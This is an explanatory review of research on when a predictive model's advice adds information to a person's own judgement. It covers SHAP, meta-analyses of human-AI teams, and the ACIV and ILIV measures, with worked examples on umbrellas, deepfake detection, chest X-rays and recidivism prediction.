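# Explanations that show where a model's advice adds to a person's own judgement

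## Complementary advice, and why explaining a prediction is not enough

In many workplaces, a predictive model gives an estimate and a person makes the decision. The software often explains the estimate, usually by listing features of the case (the age of a house, a patient's blood pressure) and showing how much each one raised or lowered the estimate. Newer methods try to show where the estimate contains information that the person's own judgement lacks. The case for these methods rests partly on the mathematics of ordinary explanations and partly on a long series of experiments with disappointing results.

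*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment on house prices. On one screen, the participant has guessed 160,000 dollars for a house built in 1900, with 1,627 square feet of living space above ground, a two-car garage and no fireplace. The screen then shows a model's estimate of 134,900 dollars, and the participant must decide how far to move towards it. The gap of 25,100 dollars is a strong reason to move if the estimate reflects something the participant could not see, or saw but did not account for, and a weak reason if the model used the same facts and handled them no better.

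The model's estimate is *advice*, a prediction or recommendation that a person sees before making the final decision. The guess of 160,000 dollars is a *first-round judgement*, the decision a person records before seeing the advice. Psychologists call this arrangement a judge-advisor system. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) explain in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* that without a first-round judgement, a researcher cannot tell whether people followed the advice or would have reached the same answer anyway.

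*Complementary performance* means that the person and the model together do better than either does alone. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) formalize this as a requirement that the team's average error be lower than both the person's and the model's alone. They note that nobody can check this condition until the true answers are known, that two poor judges can meet it by doing slightly better together, and that it doesn't measure how large the gain was or how much time and effort it took.

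*Complementary information* is information that could improve a decision and is not already part of an agent's judgement. The agent may never have had it, or may have had access to it and not used it. Complementary information makes complementary performance possible but does not guarantee it, since the person still has to notice the information and give it the right weight.

### Scoring a decision

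Whether information "could improve a decision" depends on how one scores decisions. The *payoff* is the score a decision receives once the truth is known. For probabilities, a common choice is the Brier score. One version is 1 − (*p* − *ω*)², where *p* is the reported probability and *ω* is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a person believes there is a 70% chance that a house will sell for more than 150,000 dollars. Reporting 0.7 gives a payoff of 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 if the house sells for more than that and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 if it does not. Given the person's belief, the average payoff is 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. The table compares this with two other reports, and with a payoff that subtracts the absolute difference between report and outcome instead of the squared difference.

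| Reported probability | Average Brier payoff | Average payoff with plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 (the true belief) | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Under the Brier score, people get the best average score by reporting their true beliefs, whereas under plain distance they do better by claiming to be certain. A payoff that is highest on average for true reports is called a *proper scoring rule*. Research on advice needs one because a change of answer should reflect a change of belief, and when the payoff rewards exaggeration, it may not. For prices, mean squared error is also proper, and Guo, Wu and colleagues prefer it for that reason to percentage error, which is not.

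### How SHAP divides a prediction

A *feature attribution* explains a model's output by giving each input feature a share of it. One widely used attribution is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among players whose contributions depend on one another.

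Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Shapley Values* explains the calculation using a flat as an example. A model predicts a price of €300,000 for the flat, while its average prediction for all flats is €310,000. The flat has an area of 50 square metres, is on the second floor, has a park nearby and does not allow cats. The calculation divides the difference of −€10,000 among these four features.

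The method first requires a way to remove a feature, such as the floor a flat is on. Most models cannot run with a blank input, so the method fills in the floors of other flats in the data and averages the resulting predictions. This average is what the model would predict for the flat, on average, if its floor were unknown.

A feature's marginal contribution is the change in the prediction when it joins a given set of other features. For example, the cat ban can join the set that contains the park and the area. The floor is not in that set, so its value comes from a randomly drawn flat, and with the ban in place the model predicts €310,000. When the pet rule also comes from the drawn flat, which allows cats, the prediction rises to €320,000. The ban therefore contributed −€10,000 in this draw. Averaging over many draws gives a steadier figure.

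The contribution may differ when the ban joins another set, because features interact. The method therefore goes through every set that the other three features can form, eight in all, and takes a weighted average:

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\ldots,p\}\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *p* is the number of features, *S* is a set of features that leaves out feature *j*, and *v*(*S*) is the prediction averaged over the features outside *S*, with those in *S* kept at their actual values. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before *j*. With four features, the empty set and the set of all three other features each get a weight of 1/4, and each of the six sets of one or two features gets 1/12.

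The orderings also show why the scores add up. Start with no feature known, where *v* equals the model's average prediction, and add the features one at a time until all are known, where *v* equals the prediction itself. Along any such path the steps sum to the whole distance, so their average over all paths does too:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{p}\phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

In Molnar's illustration, the park might contribute +€30,000, the area +€10,000, the floor nothing and the cat ban −€50,000, for a total of −€10,000. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive attribution has this property together with two others: a missing feature gets no share, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

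The method has known weaknesses. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so in practice software evaluates only a sample of them. Filling blanks with values from other cases can produce implausible flats when features are correlated, as area and number of rooms are. A feature's score also does not predict what would happen if someone changed that feature.

### What the scores leave out

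The screen with the house from 1900 also showed a SHAP table. The missing fireplace lowered the estimate by 13,300 dollars, the year of construction by 7,500, "Feature Y" by 6,200 and the garage by 1,100. "Feature X" raised it by 4,800 and the living area by 1,000. The six scores sum to −22,300 dollars, which implies an average prediction of about 157,200.

Everything in that table comes from the model and data about houses. The Shapley formula has no term for the participant's guess, so someone who guessed 160,000 dollars and someone who guessed 135,000 would see the same six numbers. It has no term for the true price either, so the scores would still add up exactly if an engineer trained the model on shuffled prices and its estimates were worthless.

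A feature can therefore have a large score without adding anything to a person's judgement. Anyone can see that the house has no fireplace, and if people's guesses are already lower for such houses by as much as prices are, the 13,300 dollars give them no new information. Participants could not interpret Features X and Y, because the experimenters had disguised them. The 6,200 dollars for Feature Y might therefore be more useful, although the number is less than half as large. To find out, one would have to look at houses for which people made the same guess and check whether Feature Y still helps to predict the price. Guo, Wu and colleagues used this idea to build ILIV-SHAP, an attribution method that divides the value the advice adds to the person's judgement among the features, instead of dividing the prediction.

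Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove a more general result in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. An explanation computed from the features and the prediction cannot raise the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker who already sees all of them and knows how they relate to the truth, because it adds no information. An explanation may still help real people use information they would otherwise miss. The benefit then depends on what they miss, which an ordinary attribution does not take into account.

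### The record of ordinary explanations

By around 2020, many studies had found that people made better decisions when a model's predictions came with explanations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) reviewed those studies and found that in nearly all of them, the model alone would have done better than the person with the model's help. The explanations had brought people's decisions closer to those of a more accurate model, which people could have done with less effort by always following its advice.

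Their own experiment removed that confound by using items on which the model was about as accurate as an unaided person. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging the sentiment of beer reviews, judging the sentiment of book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Some participants saw the model's recommendation with a confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a short written argument.

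Complementary performance appeared in every task, but explanations did not add to it. On beer reviews, people reached 89% accuracy with the confidence score alone and 88% when the software also highlighted the words behind the recommendation. Explanations often led people to accept more of the advice whether it was right or wrong, which raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong. Showing explanations for both answers whenever the model was unsure did no better overall, and neither did explanations from a human expert. Casolin and colleagues later compared feature-based and example-based explanations among 274 people and found that neither improved on advice without explanations.

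The broadest summary of that period is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that statistically pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. On average, human-AI teams performed considerably better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

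The losses occurred in decision tasks, where people choose among fixed options (*g* = −0.27). Creation tasks such as writing showed a small gain that could be due to chance. The relative strength of the person and the model mattered more than the type of task. The team beat both members when the person was the better judge (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the model alone when the model was better (*g* = −0.54). Neither an explanation from the model nor a confidence score made a significant difference.

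| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Together | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews, accuracy | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% | Bansal and colleagues, from an earlier study |
| House prices, average error in dollars | 331,000 | 200,000 | 232,000 | Bansal and colleagues, from an earlier study |
| Beer reviews, accuracy | 82% | 84% | 89% | Bansal and colleagues, own experiment |
| Fake hotel reviews, accuracy | 55% | 73% | 69% | Vaccaro and colleagues, from an earlier study |
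| Bird images, accuracy | 81% | 73% | 90% | Vaccaro and colleagues, from an earlier study |

The second hotel-review study and the bird study used the same interface and participant pool, and their models were equally accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the advice, and that people who are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews cannot tell a good recommendation from a bad one. The experiments did not test this hypothesis.

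*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a different account of why explanations fail. It argues that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the advice. Suppose a model reports that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person must trust the claim or solve the maze, but if the model draws the path, the person can check it at a glance. A list of influential features describes how the model reached its answer but does not help the person check that answer. In the paper's survey of 29 experimental comparisons, all five with checkable explanations produced complementary performance. Of the other 24, 21 did not, and in the remaining three it was unclear whether the explanations had contributed anything.

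The split is striking, although Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves after the results were published. Their argument also implies that explanations are unlikely to help with many decisions, because nobody can verify a house price before the sale or a forecast of reoffending before the years have passed. In such cases an explanation would have to help in some other way, such as by telling people how much the advice adds to what they have already considered.

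### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Most of the experiments behind that record used classifiers that are now old. The same team's follow-up, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI, and AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data. The October 2026 run pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35), though only 171 effect sizes allowed the second comparison. Teams that divided the work between person and machine did better on both comparisons. Explanations were now associated with larger gains over people working alone, but people can also make such gains by simply accepting more advice from a stronger model.

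Two smaller studies also found no benefit from adding explanations to predictions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered after seeing a prediction and again after seeing its explanation. Accuracy stayed at 33.67% where the prediction was wrong and fell from 64.81% to 62.04% where it was right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of 80 people beat the model's accuracy when they saw only its prediction. A similar share did so with a neutral explanation from a language model, and fewer did with a persuasive one.

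The way researchers run these experiments may be part of the problem. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When participants received explanations without this feedback, the human–AI pair performed clearly worse than its better member alone (*g* = −0.31). With feedback the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.30), but it is based on 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero. None of the studies deliberately varied feedback. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every item whether they had been right, and explanations still added nothing, so feedback is probably not enough.

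Conversation may be a more promising route. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) studied 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in dialogue with one of two language models from 2024. Alone, people got 55.5% right. Working with GPT-4o, the stronger model, raised their accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, to above the 71% that the model scored alone. They improved even on questions that the model could not solve alone.

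Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same statistical method to Bansal's data, in which people received advice once and could not reply to it. The gains came almost entirely from people deferring when the model was right, and assisted people did worse than unassisted people on every item the model got wrong. The team's advantage over its better member did not generalise beyond the particular LSAT questions in the study, though it did generalise for the two review tasks.

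*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives a formal analysis of when one-way advice can produce complementary performance, and concludes that each side must correct enough of the other's errors. If decisions are yes-or-no and people never abandon an answer that the advice confirms, the paper's definitions imply that the team beats the model only if people keep a right answer against wrong advice more often than they keep a wrong answer against right advice.

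*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for that condition from ten datasets on tasks such as skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. In 21% of cases, the advice was right and contradicted the person, who adopted it only 34% of the time. In 13%, it was wrong and contradicted the person, who resisted it 80% of the time. Multiplying these averages gives only rough estimates. People resisted the model's errors in about 10% of all cases but rejected its correct advice in about 14%, so on average the team was less accurate than the model alone. They switched to wrong advice in under 3% of cases.

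The researchers propose that a person judge each case without seeing the model's advice, and that a second person decide when the first person and the model disagree. In simulations from the recorded answers, this beat ordinary advice in all ten datasets and explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons, but it required a second opinion in 22% to 49% of cases. If one person must decide with the advice in view, persuading them to accept more of it can improve their accuracy only up to a point. Someone who accepted all the advice in these datasets would be right 77% of the time, exactly as often as the model. To do better, they would have to know when the advice adds something to their own judgement.

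## Deepfakes and chest X-rays: measuring what information people leave unused

To tell people when advice adds to their judgement, someone first has to measure how much it adds. Accuracy is not enough, because a model that is right 80% of the time may be right only on cases people already get right, while a less accurate model may be right on cases people get wrong. In *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) compare how well an ideal decision-maker could do with a person's decisions alone and with those decisions plus the advice. (This is the paper with the house-price experiment, under its other title.) Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) had introduced the idea in a workshop paper, *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, where they called it "information gain" and tried it on judgements of deepfake videos.

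### The ideal decision-maker and the umbrella

The ideal decision-maker knows how often each signal occurs together with each outcome. A *signal* is anything observed before deciding, such as a feature of the case, a model's prediction or another person's judgement. On seeing a signal, the ideal decision-maker works out the probability of each outcome and takes the decision with the highest expected payoff. The *rational benchmark* is the average payoff this produces:

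$$R(V)=\mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_{d}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[S(d,\omega)\mid V=v\bigr]\Bigr]$$

Here *V* is the signal, *v* its value in a given case, *d* the decision, *ω* the truth and *S* the payoff. Without a signal, the ideal decision-maker can only make the same decision every time, and *R*(∅) is the best average payoff from doing so. The *information value* of a signal is *R*(*V*) − *R*(∅).

Guo and colleagues illustrate payoffs with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella. A person loses 100 points for being caught in the rain without an umbrella, 50 for carrying one on a dry day, and none otherwise. Carrying the umbrella is therefore the better choice when the chance of rain is above one third.

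Suppose it rains on 30% of days. A forecaster says "likely" on a third of days, when the chance of rain is 0.5, and "unlikely" on the rest, when it is 0.2. A barometer divides the "likely" days evenly into days with a 0.9 chance of rain and days with a 0.1 chance, but its reading makes no difference on "unlikely" days.

| What the decision-maker knows | Share of days | Chance of rain | Better choice | Expected payoff |
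|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | all | 0.3 | no umbrella | −30 |
| "Likely" | 1/3 | 0.5 | umbrella | −25 |
| "Unlikely" | 2/3 | 0.2 | no umbrella | −20 |
| "Likely", barometer low | 1/6 | 0.9 | umbrella | −5 |
| "Likely", barometer high | 1/6 | 0.1 | no umbrella | −10 |

With the forecast alone, the average payoff is (−25 × 1/3) + (−20 × 2/3) = −21.67, so the forecast has an information value of 8.33. Adding the barometer raises the average on "likely" days from −25 to −7.5, and the overall average to −15.83. The barometer therefore adds 5.83 points beyond the forecast's value.

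That last figure is the *agent-complementary information value*, or ACIV. For a signal *V* and an agent's decisions *D*, the definition is

$$\mathrm{ACIV}(V;D)=R(D\cup V)-R(D)$$

The agent may be a person, a model or a person using a model. The definition treats the agent's decisions as one more signal, assuming that any information the agent used will show up as variation in those decisions. If the forecaster mixed up the two words every day, *R*(*D*) would still be −21.67, because the ideal decision-maker knows the track record and would read "unlikely" as a warning. *R*(*D*) is therefore the payoff that the ideal decision-maker could get from someone's answers, which may be much higher than the person's own score.

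A signal's ACIV can differ from its value when used alone. If the barometer reads low on half of the "unlikely" days too, someone with only the barometer would average −22.5, a gain of 7.5 over knowing nothing. Part of that gain disappears once the forecast is available, because the forecast and the barometer provide some of the same information.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, independently derive the same difference and prove that the ratio of a signal's added value to its value alone can be any number from zero upwards. The ratio can be very large for a rare disease, when neither the doctor's observations nor the model's prediction is strong enough to justify treatment but the two together are. Their definition starts from what the person knows, whereas ACIV starts from what the person decided. If a doctor sees a warning sign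 and fails to act on it, Amin and colleagues count the sign as information the doctor already has, while Guo and colleagues count it as unused. ACIV is more useful for designing explanations, because they are often meant to make people use information they can already see.

### Signals that only work in combination

Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, and the outcome to predict is whether the coins land on different sides (the XOR, or "exclusive or", function from logic). Seeing one coin does not help, because the chance that the other differs is still one half, but seeing both gives the answer. Under the Brier score, each coin alone has an ACIV of zero, and the pair has an ACIV of 0.25, the difference in score between always answering 50% and always being right.

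A researcher who tested signals one at a time would discard both coins. The workshop paper therefore divided ACIV among signals using the Shapley value, the same rule SHAP uses to divide a prediction. Each coin adds nothing when it is added first and 0.25 when it is added second, so each gets the average, 0.125.

Seven signals already form 128 sets to evaluate, so Guo and colleagues also give a faster method. It picks the signal with the highest ACIV, adds it to the decisions, and repeats the search among the remaining signals. This method ranks signals in the same order as the Shapley value if each signal adds less the more signals are already present. The coins violate that condition, so the faster method would give the whole 0.25 to whichever coin it picked second.

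### Estimating the value from records

Nobody knows the true frequencies that the ideal decision-maker would, so researchers estimate them from records of past cases, each with a signal, a person's decision and an outcome. If the signals take only a few values, researchers can count how often each outcome follows each combination. Counting fails with images or text because almost every case is unique, so each one seems to predict its own outcome perfectly. Guo and colleagues warn in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that the benchmark may then appear perfect by accident. They group similar cases and check the result on cases not used in the grouping.

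The method for estimating ACIV uses two fitted predictors in place of counting:

1. Fit a model that predicts the outcome from the person's decision and the signal together.
2. Fit another that predicts the outcome from the person's decision alone.
3. For every case, convert each predicted probability into the decision with the highest expected payoff.
4. Score both sets of decisions against the truth, average them, and subtract the second average from the first.

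The estimated ACIV depends on how good the predictors are. Guo and colleagues prove that correcting systematic errors in the predicted probabilities can raise the estimate by at most twice the *calibration error* of the first predictor, multiplied by the range of the payoff. Calibration error is the average gap between the probabilities a model gives and how often the event then happens. If it rains on 60% of the days when a model gives a 70% chance of rain, the gap for those days is 0.1.

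They tried three kinds of predictor on chest X-ray data to estimate the value of the image information, with no human judgement in the baseline. The Brier payoff runs from 0 to 1, so the bound is twice the calibration error.

| Predictor | Calibration error | Estimated value | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.039 | 0.086 | 0.078 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.026 | 0.108 | 0.052 |
| Neural network | 0.036 | 0.076 | 0.072 |

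The neural network made the most accurate predictions but produced the lowest estimate, while gradient boosting had the lowest calibration error and the highest estimate. Guo and colleagues conclude that calibration is the better guide to choosing a predictor. Three predictors on one dataset are not much evidence for that, and the bounds are large compared with the estimates. A well-calibrated predictor can also miss useful information. For example, a model that gives every patient the average rate of disease is perfectly calibrated, so its bound is zero, but it would assign no value to any signal. It seems sensible to require both low calibration error and accurate predictions, and to report how much the estimate varies between predictors.

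### When people disagree about the payoff

ACIV depends on the payoff, which people often disagree about. For example, doctors may judge a missed diagnosis more harshly in a younger patient than in an older one. A hospital choosing between two models would like to know whether one adds more to its doctors' judgements regardless of how anyone weighs the errors.

Guo and colleagues test this with *V-shaped scoring rules*, each of which stands for a choice between two actions with a particular threshold. For a threshold *μ* of up to one half, the payoff is

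$$S_\mu(d,\omega)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12-\tfrac12\cdot\dfrac{\omega-\mu}{1-\mu} & \text{if } d\le\mu\\[2mm]\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\dfrac{\omega-\mu}{1-\mu} & \text{if } d>\mu\end{cases}$$

and the rules for higher thresholds are mirror images. The umbrella problem is the rule with a threshold of one third, on a scale 100 times as large. The barometer's ACIV under that rule is 0.0583.

For yes-or-no outcomes, every payoff is a weighted sum of these rules, provided that people take the best action for their beliefs. So if one signal is worth at least as much as another at every threshold, it is worth at least as much for every payoff. Statisticians call such a signal *Blackwell more informative*, after David Blackwell, who studied this ordering in 1951. The researchers compare the ACIVs at thresholds spaced 0.01 apart.

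Often neither signal is more useful for everyone. For example, a humidity gauge might split the forecaster's "unlikely" days evenly into days with no chance of rain and days with a 40% chance, and add nothing on "likely" days. Someone who takes an umbrella for a 5% risk would benefit from the gauge, which identifies the dry days, but not from the barometer, since even its best reading leaves a 10% risk. Someone who takes an umbrella only when the risk is at least 50% would benefit only from the barometer. In such a case, which instrument adds more depends on how much people mind getting wet.

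### Deepfakes

In *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021) showed people ten-second videos of unknown actors and asked how confident they were that each was a deepfake, a video altered by a neural network. After each answer, participants saw a computer vision model's estimate of the probability that the video was a deepfake and could revise their answer. The model had beaten more than 2,000 others in a public competition.

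Groh's two-round experiment had 304 recruited participants and 9,188 who came across the website. The recruited participants identified 66% of videos correctly at first and 73% after seeing the model's prediction. The model was right on 80% of the 50 main videos but 65% of the full competition set. Guo and colleagues give the number of participants in this experiment as 5,524, but that many took part in Groh's other experiment, in which people picked the fake from a pair of videos and got no advice.

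For the reanalysis, Guo and colleagues used the Brier score and seven features that Groh's team had labelled by hand: whether the video was grainy, blurry or dark, and whether it showed a flickering face, two people, a distracting floating object or anyone with dark skin. The lower end of their scale is 0.75, the score an ideal decision-maker with no signal gets by always answering 50%. The upper end is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees all seven features, the model's predictions and both rounds of human answers. The model's predictions hold about 65% of the available information value, people's first-round judgements about 15%, and their revised judgements about 30%.

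If participants had copied the model, their revised answers would have contained 65% of the information. They left more than half of that unused. This may be because they changed their answer in only 24% of trials in Groh's records, and the recruited participants typically spent three seconds on the decision. The low figure for unaided judgement is partly due to noise. When Groh and colleagues averaged the recruited participants' answers to each video, the average was right on 76% of videos, ten percentage points better than the participants did individually. ACIV computed over individual answers counts information as missing if noise hides it in each person's answers, even when averaging those answers would reveal it.

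The clearest result comes from Guo and colleagues' workshop paper. Of the seven features, flickering faces had the most unused value over people's judgements and the least over the model's. Unlike people, the model had already used nearly all the information in the flicker.

This is compatible with the original study, in which recruited participants were 24 percentage points more accurate when a face flickered. People clearly responded to the flicker, or to something that came with it, but ACIV measures how much a feature still helps once their answers are known. If people answer "70% fake" both for flickering videos and for genuine videos that merely look odd, their answer doesn't distinguish between the two, and learning that the face flickered still helps. An explanation that pointed out the flicker might therefore be useful even to people who sometimes notice it. The workshop paper suggests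 that explanations use features whose remaining value is high for people and low for the model.

Seeing the model's prediction did little to help people use the information they had missed. Most features had about as much unused value in people's revised answers as in their first ones, though people made slightly better use of the flicker. People left their answers unchanged in three quarters of trials, so it seems more likely that they mostly ignored the advice than that they relied on it without processing the information in it, as Guo and colleagues conclude. If people had relied heavily on the model, their revised answers would have reflected the information in its predictions, including information about flicker.

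The feature results also rest on less data than the number of participants suggests. Thousands of people watched the videos, but there were only about 50 videos, each with one set of features and one model prediction. More viewers make the estimate of human judgement more precise, but they don't add evidence about how flickering relates to whether a video is fake.

### Private information that stands in for a feature

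The main objection to ACIV is that a low value, which means a feature would add little to someone's decisions, does not show that the person used the feature. Suppose the forecaster in the umbrella example has never seen a barometer but has a knee that aches when the air pressure drops. If the forecasts already reflect the ache, the barometer will add little to them. The ache is *private information*, which the forecaster has and the researcher does not, and it provides much the same information as the barometer.

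Guo and colleagues accept the objection and say that ACIV cannot establish that a person used a particular signal. This limitation affects one of their own results, in which the label for dark skin added less to people's judgements than to the model's. They suggest that people relied on it more than the model did. But only 12 of the 50 videos showed someone with dark skin, so anything else those 12 had in common, such as the lighting, might explain the result equally well.

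How serious the problem is depends on the purpose. Someone designing an explanation wants to know which features would add information to people's judgements. If a feature adds none, there is no informational reason to highlight it, whether people used it or got the same information elsewhere. Someone investigating whether people judge videos by skin colour needs to know which of the two happened, and ACIV cannot distinguish them.

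An experiment can test whether people use a feature by changing that feature and leaving the rest alone. To do this for faces, Groh and colleagues turned some videos upside down, split the actors' faces horizontally in others, and put a black bar over the eyes in a third set. The recruited participants' accuracy fell by four to six percentage points, which is good evidence that they had been relying on how a face normally looks.

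High values are easier to interpret. If the estimate is sound and a feature still adds a lot of information once the decisions are known, then the decisions lack that information, regardless of where the person was looking. A high value doesn't show why. The person may have missed the feature, misread it, or seen it without knowing what it meant, and each of these would call for a different explanation on the screen.

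Private information also affects the upper end of the scale, because the 65%, 15% and 30% in the deepfake study are shares of the value in the recorded signals only. Participants also saw four videos of Kim Jong-un and Vladimir Putin, two of them fake, and could draw on what they knew about the two men. The model put the probability that the fake videos were fake at 2% and 8%. After seeing these figures, recruited participants correctly identified the fake Kim video 34% of the time, down from 56%, and the fake Putin video 55% of the time, down from 70%. Whether a politician would say such a thing was probably the most useful information anyone had, but none of the seven labels covers it.

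### Chest X-rays

The same measure can help to choose a model before anyone uses it. Guo and colleagues took chest X-rays and radiologists' reports from a large teaching hospital in Boston and trained five image models to detect cardiac dysfunction. They used two blood tests to determine whether each patient had the condition. To represent the radiologists' judgement, they used a rule-based program to label each report positive, negative or uncertain. The test set contained 12,229 images.

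Each of the five models added information to the radiologists' labels, worth at least 20% of the total value available from the labels and all five models together. The labels also added information to every model. VisionTransformer added the most and Inception v3 the least at every threshold the researchers tested, so a hospital could choose between these two without agreeing on how bad a missed diagnosis is compared with a false alarm.

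It would probably have made the same choice without ACIV. The usual measure of such models is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. VisionTransformer had the highest AUC at 0.80 and Inception v3 the lowest at 0.76. Amin and colleagues show that the model that performs best alone need not be the best complement to a person, but these X-rays are not an example. A more persuasive demonstration would be a case in which the less accurate model added more to the doctors' judgement and doctors then did better with it.

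The 20% may also be too high. A radiologist's report can run to several sentences, but the program reduced each report to one of three labels. Anything else the radiologist wrote counts as missing from the human judgement. The radiologists were also describing an image for other doctors, not predicting the result of a blood test. Some of the information the models seemed to add may be information the radiologists had but weren't asked for.

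### Available value and actual gains

If ACIV is to guide the design of advice, it should be related to how much people improve when they receive the advice. Guo and colleagues checked this on four tasks from two-round experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues. ACIV and improvement did not rank the tasks in exactly the same order. Advice had the lowest ACIV in the task about cities, yet people gained more from it there than in the task about census data. Four tasks are too few to tell whether the cities task is an exception or the relation is weak in general.

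There are good reasons to expect that some people will gain more than the ACIV and others less. They may gain less because they use the advice badly. Amin and colleagues express the benefit of advice as its added value minus a "behavioral penalty" for imperfect use, so advice makes decisions worse when the penalty exceeds the added value. They study the penalty from counting the same evidence twice. For example, a doctor might see a worrying test result, then treat a model's warning as independent confirmation even though it is based largely on that result. In their model, advice that overlaps moderately with the person's own information does harm unless the AI is good enough to make up for the double counting. When the overlap is high, people with advice never do better than both the person alone and the AI alone. These results are theoretical and assume that people ignore the overlap entirely.

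People may also gain more than the ACIV. The measure compares an ideal reading of their decisions alone with an ideal reading of their decisions and the advice together, but real people start from their own score, which can be well below the ideal reading of their answers. The forecaster who always mixes up "likely" and "unlikely" would benefit greatly from a model that repeated the same forecast with the words the right way round, even though that model's ACIV would be zero. Similarly, advice with well-calibrated probabilities can help people who are too confident, even if it adds no information that helps tell the cases apart. Something like this could explain the result for Cities, although the comparison of the four tasks does not test it.

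Unlike the ideal decision-maker, people usually do not know how reliable the advice is. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) studies a rational decision-maker who lacks this knowledge and finds it much harder to construct a rule that makes real use of the advice and is still guaranteed to do no worse than ignoring it. The gap between 30% and 65% in the deepfake study therefore does not necessarily mean that participants were careless. They did not know how often the model was right, and they had no record from which to learn when to trust it.

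The paper proposes that developers explicitly train language models to supply complementary information, and *ComplLLM* (2026) describes a way to do this using complementary information value as the training objective. Such training can raise the average value of advice, but someone looking at a single prediction needs to know what that prediction adds. Guo and colleagues therefore define ILIV, an instance-level version of ACIV that measures the value of one particular prediction.

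## Recidivism prediction: from the measure to an explanation of one case

Guo and colleagues demonstrate ILIV and ILIV-SHAP on predictions of recidivism (whether a defendant will be arrested again). ILIV-SHAP scores divide ILIV among the features of a case. They use data from COMPAS, a widely used American tool for scoring a defendant's risk of reoffending.

### The value of one reading

The barometer in the umbrella example had an ACIV of 5.83 points. Suppose it reads low on half of the days with each forecast. When it reads low, the ideal decision-maker takes an umbrella on "likely" days and leaves it at home on "unlikely" days, as they would without a barometer. A low reading is therefore worth nothing under this payoff, even though it raises the chance of rain on "likely" days from 50% to 90%.

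A high reading lowers the chance of rain on "likely" days to 10%. The decision-maker now leaves the umbrella at home and loses 10 points on average instead of 45, a gain of 35. On "unlikely" days the reading changes nothing. A third of the days with a high reading are "likely" days, so a high reading is worth 35/3 = 11.67 points on average. A low reading is worth 0. The two readings are equally common, so the ACIV is the average of 11.67 and 0, which is 5.83.

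ILIV is this value of one reading. In full, the definition is

$$\mathrm{ILIV}^{v}(v';D)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[S(d^{*}(v',D),\omega)\mid V=v\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[S(d^{*}(D),\omega)\mid V=v\bigr]$$

Here *v* is the actual value of the signal, *v′* is the value someone tells the decision-maker, *D* is the person's own judgement, and *d*\* is the best decision given the information in the brackets. Both averages cover the cases in which the signal is *v*.

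For a true reading, *v′* equals *v*. Averaging the first term over all readings, weighted by how often each occurs, gives the ideal decision-maker's payoff with the judgement and the signal together. Averaging the second gives the payoff with the judgement alone. The difference is the ACIV:

$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\bigl[\mathrm{ILIV}^{v}(v;D)\bigr]=R(D\cup V)-R(D)=\mathrm{ACIV}(V;D)$$

A true reading never has a negative ILIV, because the ideal decision-maker can always ignore it. But ILIV is an average over outcomes. On one in ten "likely" days with a high reading, it rains anyway and the decision-maker gets wet. Similarly, a prediction with a high ILIV can make a particular decision worse.

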